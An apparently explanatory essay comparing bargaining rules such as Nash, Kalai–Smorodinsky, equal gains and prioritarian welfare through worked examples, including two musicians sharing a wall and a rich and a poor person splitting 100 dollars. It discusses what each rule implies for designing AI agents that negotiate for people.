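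Nash described symmetry as a matter of equal bargaining skill. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) explains that without symmetry, the remaining conditions allow any weighted product, in which each person's gain is raised to an exponent that represents their bargaining power. Squaring Jack's gain, for example, moves the deal to (9, 6). A designer who trains agents on the unweighted product has therefore decided that a principal should get nothing extra for having a cleverer agent.

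The Nash rule can also be derived by replacing the other three conditions with the coin toss from earlier. As Rachmilevitch recounts, Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that it is the only rule that satisfies independence and always gives both parties at least what the toss would. This argument is probably easier to put to Bill and Jack than symmetry and rescaling, but it still needs independence.

### A price cap of 80 dollars

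Nash defended independence by imagining two people who have agreed on the fair deal from a large set. They should be willing to promise not to pursue certain other deals, since they didn't want those anyway. The promise leaves them with a smaller set and the same fair deal.

Most criticism of Nash's axioms is aimed at independence. In the earlier bicycle sale, the seller would accept 60 dollars, the buyer would pay 100, and the Nash rule sets the price at 80. If a new law forbade prices above 80, independence would keep the price the same. A critic would say that the buyer has then made all the concessions, because the seller gets the most she now can, a gain of 20, while the buyer gets only half of the 40 he could have hoped for.

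The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule responds to the cap. The seller's largest possible gain has fallen to 20 while the buyer's is still 40, so the buyer should gain twice as much as the seller, which puts the price at about 73.33. A defender of Nash's rule can fairly ask why a cap of 80 should lower a price that was already legal. The objection seems right here, because the law is no evidence of what either person deserves. It would be less clearly right if the high prices were unavailable because the seller had bargained them away in exchange for something.

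Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence with a different condition. They noticed that under the Nash rule, someone can lose when his own prospects improve. Suppose Bill offers to add a small favour to the swap that gives him 14 and Jack 4, but to no other swap. The favour costs Bill 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to Jack, so a new deal becomes available at (13.5, 4.5). Its product is 60.75, compared with 60 for (12, 5), so the Nash rule now selects the new deal, and Jack's gain falls from 5 to 4.5. Yet every earlier deal is still available, and for any gain Bill might demand, Jack can now get at least as much as before.

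Their condition, individual monotonicity, rules this out. Let *g*(*x*) be the most Jack can gain when Bill gains *x*. If *g*(*x*) does not fall for any *x*, and Bill's best hope is unchanged, then Jack must not end up with less. The same holds with the names swapped. The favour does not change the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal.

This condition, Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance together single out the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The proof starts with fewer options than Bill and Jack really have, whereas Nash's started with more. If the utilities are rescaled so that each person's best hope is 1, the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal is (0.62, 0.62). If Bill and Jack could choose only among that deal, no deal, (1, 0), (0, 1) and lotteries between them, the options would be symmetric, so the rule would have to pick (0.62, 0.62). Adding back the other real deals changes neither person's best hope,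 so by monotonicity neither can end up with less. No deal is better than (0.62, 0.62) for one person without being worse for the other, so the choice stays there.

A designer who wants scale invariance, symmetry and Pareto optimality has to choose between independence and monotonicity. Among rules with those three properties, only the Nash rule satisfies independence and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies monotonicity, and the two rules lead to different deals.

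Some theorists have looked for a compromise between the two rules. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) relaxes the disputed axiom and derives a family of rules that connects them. Rachmilevitch proposes that each person should get at least the smaller of the amounts the two rules would give him. This would leave Bill and Jack very little to argue about, because Jack's chance of keeping the knife would have to be between zero and 14%.

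### When Bill and Jack get money

Nash ended his example by letting Bill and Jack pay each other. If we measure utility in money, they can maximise their total gain and then divide it with a side payment. Bill keeps the ball and trades the book for the pen, toy and knife. He gains 18 from this trade and Jack gains nothing, so Bill pays Jack 9. Helmedag works out prices that produce the same result. Each price is halfway between the two people's valuations: 5.50 for the pen, 2.50 for the toy, 4 for the knife and 3 for the book.

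Each now gains 9, and because either could hope for as much as 18, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules all agree. Helmedag presents this as a lesson in how money can make people better off. It does raise the total from 17 to 18. But compare what each person had before:

| Rule | Without money (Bill, Jack) | With money (Bill, Jack) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 12, 5 | 9, 9 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 11.2, 5.3 | 9, 9 |
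| Equal gains | 6.75, 6.75 | 9, 9 |

Under the first two rules, introducing money leaves Bill worse off, even though he can still make every swap he could make before. He would therefore have reason to oppose it. Individual monotonicity doesn't protect him, because it applies only if the other person's best hope stays the same, and Jack's has risen from 8.5 to 18.

The equal-gains rule is the only one of the three under which both people benefit. It also satisfies a stronger condition, strong monotonicity, which means that if *S* is part of *T*, nobody gets less in *T* than in *S*. Kıbrıs proves a two-person version of a result from *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai 1977): the equal-gains rule is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry, a weak form of Pareto optimality and translation invariance. Translation invariance means that adding a constant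 to all of someone's utilities, including the utility of no deal, doesn't change anyone's gain.

The equal-gains rule is attractive in practice because it gives nobody a reason to block an improvement. Suppose two companies' purchasing agents can trade only whole pallets of goods, and someone offers them software for splitting pallets. One of the companies might do better by refusing the software under the Nash rule, but not under the equal-gains rule.

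Kalai's result gives up scale invariance. Doubling all of Jack's utilities changes none of his preferences, but equal gains then require 12 − 6*s* = 2(5 + 2*s*), and Jack's chance *s* of keeping the knife drops from 7/8 to 1/5. On the original scales, Bill now gains 10.8 and Jack 5.4. So the equal-gains rule, like the sum, needs a common scale for the two people's utilities.

The equal-gains rule satisfies only the weak form of Pareto optimality, which can also be a problem. Suppose Bill can gain at most 5 from any deal, and one deal would give him 5 and Jack 8. The rule gives them 5 each, even though Jack could gain 3 more without reducing Bill's gain. A designer could change the rule to give Jack the extra 3, but by Kalai's theorem it would no longer be strongly monotonic.

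A preference for equality does not settle which quantity to equalise, either. *Maximin Relative Improvement*, a 2026 study of fair machine learning, also lists an equal-loss rule, under which both people fall short of their best hope by the same amount. Bill would then gain about 13.7 and Jack about 4.2, each 4.3 below his best hope. These gains are less equal than those in Nash's deal.

### Prediction or advice

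Nash meant his formula to predict what his idealised bargainers would agree on. Kıbrıs distinguishes this from reading a bargaining rule as advice of the kind an arbitrator gives. A formula that predicts agreements well can still be poor advice, and vice versa.

A model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982 gives the prediction some theoretical support. In it, two people take turns proposing a split, and each refusal delays agreement by a round. Suppose they are dividing the 40 dollars from the bicycle sale, and each round of waiting multiplies the value of any share by *d*, a number between 0 and 1. The first proposer has to offer the other person as much as he would get by refusing and making his own proposal in the next round. If the proposer's share is *x*, this means *x* = 40 − *dx*, so *x* = 40/(1 + *d*). The proposer gets about 21 dollars when *d* is 0.9 and about 20.10 when *d*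 is 0.99. As both people become more patient, the split approaches the 20 dollars each that the Nash rule gives. If only one of them is patient, that person gets more, which is a believable prediction but hard to defend as fair.

Research on AI negotiators uses both readings. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) takes Nash's and Rubinstein's results as the ground truth for judging deals that language models make. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) steers a generative model's proposals toward the Nash deal, and justifies this partly by the four axioms. If agents are judged against the Nash deal, one that reaches (12, 5) passes, while one that reaches (11.2, 5.3) looks slightly irrational, although it follows a rule with equally respectable axioms. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls choosing between the two rules "a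 choice of axiom rather than of optimiser", and it would be good if more researchers who test negotiating agents stated which axioms they assume.

### What a designer accepts with each rule

| | Summed payoff | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak form only |
| Symmetry | Yes, if ties are split evenly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | No | Yes | Yes | No |
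| Independence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strong monotonicity | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nobody does worse than with no deal | Only if added as a limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the designer has to know | A common scale | The no-deal outcome | The no-deal outcome and both best hopes | The no-deal outcome and a common scale |

The last row may matter most in practice, because whoever supplies this information may have an interest in misreporting it. For example, Jack's agent could distort the common scale by doubling his reported utilities. The summed-payoff rule would then shift in his favor and allow any deal between (14, 4) and (12, 5). Under the equal-gains rule, the same exaggeration leaves him worse off, so his agent would do better to understate his gains. The exaggeration doesn't change the outcome under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky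 rules.

Parties can also manipulate those two rules by misreporting their attitude to risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, a country negotiates with the European Union over the tariff it may charge during its accession. If both sides value every change in the tariff equally, both rules set it halfway between the extremes. If the country is more averse to risk, with utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to a third of the maximum under the Nash rule and to 38% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The country would therefore benefit from appearing less cautious than it is. Kıbrıs cites a 1979 result that under the Nash rule each side always does best by reporting the least cautious version of its preferences. An agent that honestly reports its principal's caution would put that principal at a disadvantage.

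Independence is more useful to software than the argument about price caps suggests. Two agents that search for deals separately will rarely find the same ones. Under the Nash rule, an agent can miss deals that neither side would end up choosing without changing the outcome. Missing them can matter a lot under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which depends on each side's best hope, usually an extreme deal of this kind. Suppose Bill's agent finds a deal that is worth 22 to Bill and nothing to Jack. Nobody expects Jack to sign it, and the Nash deal stays at (12, 5), but the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal moves from (11.2, 5.3) to (12.4, 4.8). Bill's agent would then have a reason to look for one-sided offers or invent them.

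A designer who favors the sum of utilities can remove its dependence on units by rescaling. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives from axioms a rule that rescales each person's utilities so that the most they can hope for is 1, then adds them. For Bill and Jack, this rule picks Nash's swap, which scores 1.255 against 1.248 for the swap without the ball. However, the rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. It still doesn't determine a price for the bicycle, because the two rescaled gains add up to 1 at every price from 60 to 100.

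None of the rules in the table depends on how much Bill and Jack owned originally. If Jack also had a fortune worth 600 units, his gain from each swap would be the same, and so would the four rules' choices. The maximin and prioritarian rules do depend on initial holdings, provided that Bill's and Jack's utilities are comparable. With the original holdings, the maximin rule picks the swap in which Bill gains 2 and Jack gains 8, because both then end up with 14. A mildly prioritarian rule, which maximises the sum of the square roots of their final utilities, picks the swap in which Bill gains 14 and Jack gains 4. This is the best swap for Jack among those with the largest total gain. If Jack had the fortune, the maximin rule would give all nine goods to Bill, unless Jack could refuse.

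## A rich and a poor principal split 100 dollars

Giving Jack a fortune did not change the outcome under four of the rules because the example fixed what each good was worth to him. If an extra dollar does less good for a richer person, wealth affects the outcome under most of the rules, and some of them favour the person who already has more.

Suppose Rita has 1,000 dollars and Pete has 10. Their agents can divide another 100 dollars between them in any way, but if the agents fail to agree, neither person gets any of it. We take each person's well-being to be the natural logarithm of their wealth, so doubling someone's money does them the same amount of good however much they had. The whole 100 dollars would add 0.095 to Rita's well-being or 2.40 to Pete's. The logarithm is a rough but common assumption. *On the unequal distribution of consumer surplus*, an essay on pricing, notes that estimates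 of people's risk aversion fit a logarithm or a slightly more curved function.

| Rule | Rita gets | Pete gets | Rita gets if payoffs are in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed payoff | 0 | 100 | Anything from 0 to 100 |
| Maximin | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 63 | 37 | 50 |
| Nash | 65 | 35 | 50 |
| Equal gains | 99 | 1 | 50 |

The two middle columns measure payoffs in well-being. If Rita gets *x* dollars, her well-being rises by ln(1 + *x*/1000) and Pete's by ln(11 − *x*/10).

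Maximizing total well-being gives Pete all 100 dollars. Even then he has only 110, so the last dollar still does about nine times as much good for him as it would for Rita. The maximin rule also gives him everything, because he remains the worse off under every split. If the pot were larger than 990 dollars, both rules would raise Pete to Rita's wealth and then split the rest equally.

Equal gains in well-being require both people's wealth to grow by the same percentage. Solving 1 + *x*/1000 = 11 − *x*/10 gives *x* = 99.01, and each person becomes 9.9% richer. The rule divides the money in proportion to what they already had, so Rita is still 100 times as rich as Pete.

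Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each person gets the same fraction of their best hope:

ln(1 + *x*/1000)/0.0953 = ln(11 − *x*/10)/2.398, so *x* ≈ 63.2.

Each then gets 64% of the most utility they could have gained. Pete needs only 37 dollars to reach 64%, because his first few dollars are worth so much to him.

The Nash rule picks the split that makes the product of the two gains largest, so it depends on the percentage by which each gain changes. At an even split, one more dollar for Rita raises her gain by about 2% and lowers Pete's by just under 1%, so the product grows. The two percentages become equal when Rita has about 65 dollars, which is the split the rule picks.

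### What being poor costs Pete

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules don't compare Rita's well-being with Pete's. Pete's poverty affects the split only by making him cautious. If offered a fair coin toss for the 100 dollars, he would accept a certain 23 dollars instead, while Rita would want at least 49. Both rules give the more cautious side less, as they did with the country in the tariff talks.

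The effect grows as Pete gets poorer. The Nash rule would give Rita about 54 dollars if he started with 100 dollars, and about 76 if he started with 1. In *Bargaining and Wealth Accumulation*, Jeong (2013) found a similar effect in a model where people differ only in wealth and fear going without food. That fear weakens a poor bargainer and strengthens a rich one, which gives everyone a reason to save. Agents trained to reproduce this pattern would give Pete a smaller share because he needs the money more.

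Measured in money, all three bargaining rules would give Pete 50 dollars. A designer might measure well-being instead, in order to take people's needs seriously. That switch would reduce Pete's share by 15 dollars under the Nash rule and by 49 under equal gains, but would guarantee him all 100 dollars under the sum rule.

The bargaining rules do have one clear advantage here, which is that Rita gains something and so has a reason to accept.

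### Giving priority to the worse off

The sum favours Pete only because he gets more good out of a dollar. When the better-off person has more to gain, it favours that person instead. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, discusses a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a parent of two children can move to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city, where the other child, who has a painful handicap, could get treatment. Parfit puts the healthy child's well-being at 25 in the suburb and 20 in the city, and the other child's at 9 in the suburb and 10 in the city. The suburb has the larger sum, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the child with the handicap.

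Parfit explained this with the Priority View, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This is separate from the fact that a dollar does less good for Rita than for Pete. On Parfit's view, even an equal amount of good matters less when it goes to Rita.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the standard prioritarian formula. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the two people's final well-being, the sum scores an outcome as *w*₁ + *w*₂, while a prioritarian scores it as *g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂). The function *g* always rises but gets flatter, as a square root does.

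The prioritarian rule gives Pete all 100 dollars, as the sum does, so we need another example to tell the two rules apart. Suppose one deal leaves Rita and Pete with well-being levels of 30 and 6, and another leaves them with 25 and 9.

| Score | (30, 6) | (25, 9) | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 36 | 34 | (30, 6) |
| Sum of levels to the power 0.9 | 26.4 | 25.3 | (30, 6) |
| Sum of square roots | 7.93 | 8 | (25, 9) |
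| Lowest level | 6 | 9 | (25, 9) |

The second and third rows are both prioritarian but give different answers, and the choice changes when the power is about 0.61. Parfit accepted that his view doesn't fix how much priority to give, and that we have to use our judgement. Atkinson (1970) met the same problem with national incomes in *On the measurement of inequality*. His ranking of countries depended heavily on how much he assumed a society dislikes inequality, so he argued for stating the welfare function openly. The formula prioritarians usually borrow from him is the α-fairness family that researchers use to train agents, applied to well-being instead of rewards.

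Some AI research uses a simpler version with fixed weights. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), two AI agents debate how to allocate goods, and the prioritarian score multiplies disadvantaged people's gains by fixed weights. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) covers a single agent acting for several principals. It maximises the sum and notes that any fixed weights can be built into the rewards. With a weight of 2 for Pete, the sum would pick (25, 9). But the weight would stay at 2 even if Pete became richer than Rita, whereas a prioritarian would then give more weight to Rita's gains.

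Maximin, which people often associate with the philosopher John Rawls, gives the worst-off person absolute priority, so it would choose (25, 9) over (1,000, 8.9). In the encyclopedia's counterexample, one pill could either keep a sick man's headaches from getting slightly worse or cure a serious disease in a large group of people who are slightly better off than he is. Strict maximin gives the man the pill. That seems too extreme for a general rule, though maximin does no harm in the 100-dollar case.

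### Reasons for and against priority

Matthew Adler, a legal scholar who has developed the prioritarian view in detail, defends it by asking whose claim is stronger. If a transfer lowers Rita's well-being by one unit and raises Pete's by the same amount, each has a claim to the outcome that is better for them, and their stakes are equal. If people's levels of well-being count at all, Pete's claim must be stronger because he is worse off.

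Prioritarianism also lets agents ignore people whom the deal doesn't affect, but the generalised Gini function from the Cleanup research doesn't, because it weights people by rank. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, from worst off to best off, and a deal moves two people from 50 and 100 to 54 and 90. If an uninvolved third person is at 70, the deal raises the score from 390 to 392. If the third person is at 10, it lowers the score from 230 to 228. Two agents using this function would therefore need to know how well off the third person is before they could judge the deal.

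The most serious objection is that a prioritarian agent can overrule both of the people it represents when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose they can either toss a coin that will leave one person at 80 and the other at 20, or take 49 each. Both expect 50 from the toss, so if these numbers already reflect how they feel about risk, both would choose it. A prioritarian agent that adds the square roots of the numbers they end up with would choose 49 each, because that scores 14 and either result of the toss scores 13.4.

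A prioritarian can instead apply the square root to each person's expected well-being, which makes the coin toss the better option. But then the agent chooses the toss knowing that it will judge either result worse than the option it turned down. An agent that bargains for people should probably accept this, since otherwise it would refuse a deal that both sides want.

### Levelling down

Egalitarians, in Parfit's sense, think it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Most also care about how well off people are overall, so a simple egalitarian score is total well-being minus a penalty for inequality. This score can produce exactly the same ranking as a prioritarian one. For example, a prioritarian who adds the square roots of each person's well-being treats (30, 6) as being as good as 15.7 each, or 31.4 in total, and (25, 9) as being as good as 16 each, or 32 in total.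 An egalitarian gets the same numbers by subtracting a penalty of 4.6 from the first total, 36, and a penalty of 2 from the second, 34.

The two camps still disagree about why Pete should get more. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived below them. On the Priority View, Pete's claim likewise depends on how well off he is, not on how well off Rita is.

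The disagreement matters most when equality helps nobody. If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that brings the better off down to everyone else's level is an improvement in at least one respect. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. In his starkest example, this view implies that blinding everyone who can see would be better in one way, even though it would not help the blind.

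Egalitarians can reply that equality is only one of their values and that the loss to the sighted outweighs the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) answered that this misses the point, because a theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that levelling down is better in one respect. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he rejects the objection's assumption that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone. Many people would think it bad, for instance, if the worst murderers lived better than saints, even if this harmed nobody.

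Levelling down is a practical risk in bargaining because the agents can always walk away. The Nash deal would take Pete from 10 dollars to about 45 but widen the gap between him and Rita from 990 dollars to 1,020. An agent designed only to narrow that gap would reject the deal, while one designed to reduce the ratio between their wealth would accept it, since Rita would go from being 100 times as rich as Pete to about 24 times.

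*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) describes the same problem in machine learning. One learning program offers contracts to other programs, which produce rewards and keep a share. If its only goal were to reduce the variance in wealth, it would prefer contracts that the others refuse, so that nothing gets produced. Letting the first program keep some of the output gives it a reason to offer acceptable terms. A designer who wants less inequality would be safer with a prioritarian score, which never rises when someone loses and nobody gains.

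### Comparing Rita's well-being with Pete's

Maximin and the prioritarian rule also need a common scale for the two people, as the sum and the equal-gains rule do. Maximin requires at least knowing who is worse off. The prioritarian rule requires comparing both levels and gains, and in its usual form it also needs a meaningful zero. If we add 100 to every level in the second example, the deals become (130, 106) and (125, 109), and the sum of square roots is now higher for the first.

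Economists have long been wary of such comparisons. Perhaps Rita feels everything more intensely than Pete does, and no choice either of them makes would reveal it. According to the profile *Amartya K. Sen*, welfare economists commonly assumed that such comparisons were impossible, and Sen examined this assumption in a well-known 1970 book.

This worry seems too strong for the 100-dollar case. We would have to count Rita's well-being more than nine times as heavily as Pete's before maximizing the sum would give her a single dollar. Ordinary people make comparisons like this all the time. *Two-Person Bargaining* (Nydegger and Owen) tested thirty pairs of people and found that they constantly violated scale invariance, possibly because they compared each other's gains whenever they could. *Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq, 2021) discusses how to build comparable numbers from a person's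 preferences and circumstances, such as income and health.

Rough comparisons don't help much when the options are close, though. Parfit warned that his own figures suggested more precision than there really is, and the choice between (30, 6) and (25, 9) depends on differences of a few units.

### What an agent could find out

An agent that handles a sale can see the price and perhaps what each side says the item is worth to them. Those stated values are a poor guide to need because they also depend on wealth. If well-being is the logarithm of wealth, a person with wealth *W* will pay at most *W*(1 − e^(−*v*)) for something that adds *v* to their well-being, so the amount is proportional to wealth. Suppose Rita and Pete want the same concert ticket equally, enough to pay 5% of what they have. Rita offers 50 dollars and Pete offers 50 cents. If Pete wanted it ten times as much, he would still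 offer only about 4 dollars. Agents that maximise the sum of stated dollar values would give Rita the ticket in both cases.

Knowing each person's wealth would correct for some of this, but wealth is an incomplete measure of need. Someone with 10,000 dollars and an urgent medical bill may need another 100 dollars more than a student with 500. The agents would also have to see people's bank balances, or take each other's word for them.

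Both principals would then have a reason to lie about their wealth, and the rule would determine whether they overstate or understate it. If the agents add up well-being, Rita can raise her share from nothing to 50 dollars by claiming to have only 10. Under the Nash rule, Pete gains 15 dollars by claiming to have 1,000. If they split the money evenly, neither gains by lying.

### Leaving it to taxes

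Rita might agree that Pete needs the money more and still object to her own agent giving it to him. Governments already tax people like her to help people like Pete, and she could argue that taxes are the right way to do that.

*Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) makes the best-known version of this argument, about legal rules such as those for accident damages. Suppose high earners pay 30% income tax, and a court rule that favours the poor takes another 1% of their income. High earners then keep 69 cents of each extra dollar, as they would under a 31% tax, so both arrangements discourage work equally. Unlike the higher tax, the court rule also distorts the behaviour it regulates, for example by making rich drivers too careful and poor drivers not careful enough.

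In their worked example, an accident rule costs the richest people 1,000 dollars each and benefits the poorest by 500 dollars each, wasting an average of 250 dollars per person. A tax that leaves everyone as well off as the rule did raises an extra 250 dollars per person, which the government can return to the public.

Part of this carries over to agents. If the agents maximize total well-being, Rita gets nothing because she has 1,000 dollars. She would have got 50 if she had spent all but 10 of it beforehand, so the rule works like a tax on saving. After ten such deals, she and Pete would have 1,005 dollars each. Rita would probably stop dealing with Pete long before then, and they would miss out on trades that could have helped them both.

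Redistribution through deals is also haphazard. Kaplow and Shavell point out that court rules reach only the few people who end up in lawsuits. Agents could help Pete only when he had something to trade with a richer person, so someone with nothing to trade would get no help.

Their argument is weaker in two places. They note that contract rules rarely redistribute anything because the parties adjust the price, but here the agents' rule sets the price. And dividing a fixed 100 dollars wastes nothing, however unequal the shares, so the second source of inefficiency appears only when people change which deals they make.

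The argument also assumes that a government will raise the tax. Rita and Pete may live in different countries, or in one whose legislature has no interest in helping Pete. Kaplow and Shavell doubted that courts could redistribute much without legislators noticing. Liscow argues that legal rules can sometimes redistribute more efficiently than income taxes. Kaplow and Shavell later allowed for exceptions, but only very indirect ones.

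The philosophers behind the prioritarian formula mostly had larger decisions in mind too. Adler, in *Well-Being and Equity*, presents welfare functions as a way to evaluate government policies and other large-scale choices. Parfit set aside cases in which someone has earned or already owns what is being divided. His assumption fits the 100 dollars, since neither Rita nor Pete has a prior claim to it, but it doesn't fit a bicycle sale as well, because the seller owns the bicycle.

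If redistribution belongs in the tax system, agents should favour neither Pete for being poor nor Rita for being rich. That counts against applying the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or equal-gains rule to well-being, and also against maximin. An even split of the money ignores wealth, so it is a sensible default for ordinary sales between strangers. It is much harder to defend when Pete is bargaining over rent or medicine and no government will redistribute money to him.

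Taxes also do little about bargaining power that comes from the agents themselves. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that people with weaker agents predictably lose out in negotiations. As remedies, it discusses giving everyone a baseline level of service and letting agents deal only with others of similar ability. Either would help Pete without anyone checking his bank balance.

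## Two musicians and a thin wall: should threats and outside options count?

If Rita and Pete fail to agree, neither gets any of the 100 dollars, and neither can make that outcome worse for the other. In real bargains, one side often has that power. A supplier can stop deliveries to a factory, and a neighbour can make noise. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules all measure gains from what happens without a deal, so someone who can make that outcome worse for the other side may get a larger share.

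In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) wanted to show that game theory could help settle quarrels fairly, and used the example of two musicians in adjoining flats. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. Both want to practise in the evening, and each can hear the other through the wall.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) lists each man's utility for the four kinds of evening, from 0 for his worst to 1 for his best. Multiplying everything by 18 removes the fractions:

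| Evening | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Neither plays | 3 | 0 |
| Only Luke plays | 18 | 4 |
| Only Matthew plays | 9 | 18 |
| Both play | 0 | 2 |

Luke hates it when both play, but Matthew dislikes silence even more than both playing at once. In the Pareto-optimal deals, exactly one of them plays each evening. If Luke gets a fraction *z* of the evenings, his average payoff is 9 + 9*z* and Matthew's is 18 − 14*z*.

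Two of the rules need no disagreement point here. If the two scales are comparable, the summed-payoff rule has Matthew play every evening, because 9 + 18 is more than 18 + 4, and a maximin rule has Luke play 9 evenings in every 23, which gives the men an average payoff of about 12.5 each.

For the other rules, Braithwaite assumed that without a deal both men would play, so Luke would get 0 and Matthew 2. The Nash rule then maximises (9 + 9*z*)(16 − 14*z*) = 144 + 18*z* − 126*z*², which is largest when *z* = 1/14, so Luke would play about two evenings a month and Matthew the other 28.

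The encyclopedia attributes Matthew's larger share to his threat advantage, meaning that he is hurt less than Luke if they fail to agree and both play. If Luke is already playing, Matthew loses 2 points by joining in instead of listening. If Matthew is already playing, Luke loses 9 by joining in.

That is only part of the explanation. If a noisy evening were worth 0 to Matthew as well, the Nash rule would still give Luke only a seventh of the evenings (14%), because an evening of Matthew's trumpet is worth half as much to Luke as his own best evening. Luke therefore gains a lot from a deal even if he never plays the piano. Matthew's tolerance for noise halves Luke's share to 7%.

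Braithwaite's own solution was kinder to Luke. He wanted equal gains over the noisy evening, which required an exchange rate between the two men's utilities. He looked at how much each man would gain by switching from his most cautious strategy to the one that best holds down the other's payoff, while the other stayed cautious, and treated those two gains as equal. With the payoffs above, the gains are 6.63 for Luke and 5.525 for Matthew, so one of Matthew's points counts as 1.2 of Luke's. Equal gains then require

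9 + 9*z* = 1.2 × (16 − 14*z*), so *z* = 17/43.

Luke plays 17 evenings in every 43 and Matthew plays the other 26. *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (Vanderschraaf, 2018) gives the split as 16 to 27, but these payoffs lead to 17 and 26. Braithwaite supported his exchange rate with the geometry of a parabola, which seems unlikely to persuade Luke. If the two scales in the table count equally, the same rule gives Luke only 7 evenings in 23.

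### Silence, safety or noise

The status quo doesn't have to be a noisy evening. Suppose the two men have just moved in and neither has unpacked his instrument. The status quo is then silence, which is worth 3 to Luke and 0 to Matthew. Silence is Matthew's worst outcome, so he needs an agreement more than he did when the status quo was noise, and the Nash rule gives Luke 31% of the evenings.

Another possible baseline is the most each man can guarantee himself whatever the other does. Luke can play on a random quarter of evenings without telling Matthew which ones. If Matthew always stays silent, Luke averages ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 18 = 6.75. If Matthew always plays, Luke averages ¾ × 9 + ¼ × 0, which is also 6.75. No other plan guarantees him more. Matthew can guarantee himself 3.6 by playing on a random fifth of evenings. The Nash rule with this baseline gives Luke 39%.

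Nash suggested a third approach in 1953. Each person first commits to a threat, which he has to carry out if the talks fail. The Nash rule then takes the result of the two threats as the disagreement point. Luke's share of the evenings would be:

| | Matthew threatens silence | Matthew threatens to play |
|---|---|---|
| Luke threatens silence | 31% | 0% |
| Luke threatens to play | 100% | 7% |

Luke does better by threatening to play, no matter what Matthew threatens, and the same is true of Matthew. Two shrewd bargainers would therefore both threaten to play, which is the noisy baseline that Braithwaite assumed, and Luke would get his 1/14 again.

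It is hard to believe that Matthew would play over Luke every evening just because he had said he would, even though it would leave him worse off. A program could make such a threat more believable if the other side could inspect its code and see that it would not back down.

The other two bargaining rules also depend on the baseline:

| Without a deal | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
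| Neither plays | 31% | 44% | 52% |
| Each gets what he can guarantee | 39% | 45% | 53% |
| Both play | 7% | 36% | 30% |

Under the Nash rule, changing the baseline moves Luke's share by up to 32 percentage points. Changing the rule while keeping the baseline fixed never moves it that far. Of the three rules, Kalai–Smorodinsky is the least sensitive to the baseline in this example. That might appeal to a designer who is unsure what would happen if talks failed, though one example is weak evidence.

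A developer can also choose a baseline without noticing. Training agents on the product of their raw returns, as in some of the Cleanup experiments, implicitly sets the no-deal payoff to zero. For Luke and Matthew, this baseline would give Luke 14% of the evenings, even though zero has no special meaning on either man's scale.

### How patience turns into a better price

Being able to wait is also an advantage, and Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating proposals shows how large it can be.

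Suppose each round of delay multiplies the value of the bicycle seller's share by *d*ₛ and the buyer's by *d*ᵦ. Let *x* be the fraction of the surplus that the seller keeps when she proposes, and *y* the fraction that the buyer keeps when he proposes. As before, each proposer offers exactly what the other could get by waiting a round:

1 − *x* = *d*ᵦ*y* and 1 − *y* = *d*ₛ*x*, so *x* = (1 − *d*ᵦ)/(1 − *d*ₛ*d*ᵦ).

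Suppose the seller's share loses 1% of its value per round, while the buyer's loses 4% because he needs the bicycle for a new job. If the seller proposes first, she keeps 0.04/0.0496, or about 81%, of the 40 dollars, and the price is 92.26 dollars. If the buyer proposes first, the price is 91.94 dollars. The buyer's impatience costs him about 12 dollars, while the order of proposals changes the price by only about 30 cents.

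This connects to the weighted Nash rule, which maximises

(seller's gain)^*a* × (buyer's gain)^(1 − *a*).

As the rounds get shorter, Rubinstein's split approaches the one this rule picks when each person's weight is inversely proportional to how fast their share loses value. Rates of 1% and 4% give weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a price of 92.

Patience can outweigh a threat. If Luke were twice as patient as Matthew, the weighted rule would give him three evenings in seven, even with the noisy baseline. If Matthew were the patient one, Luke would never play. The weights can also represent other kinds of bargaining power, including the strength of a person's agent, which differs measurably between language models. A developer who estimated the weights from past deals would train agents to reproduce whatever inequalities shaped those deals.

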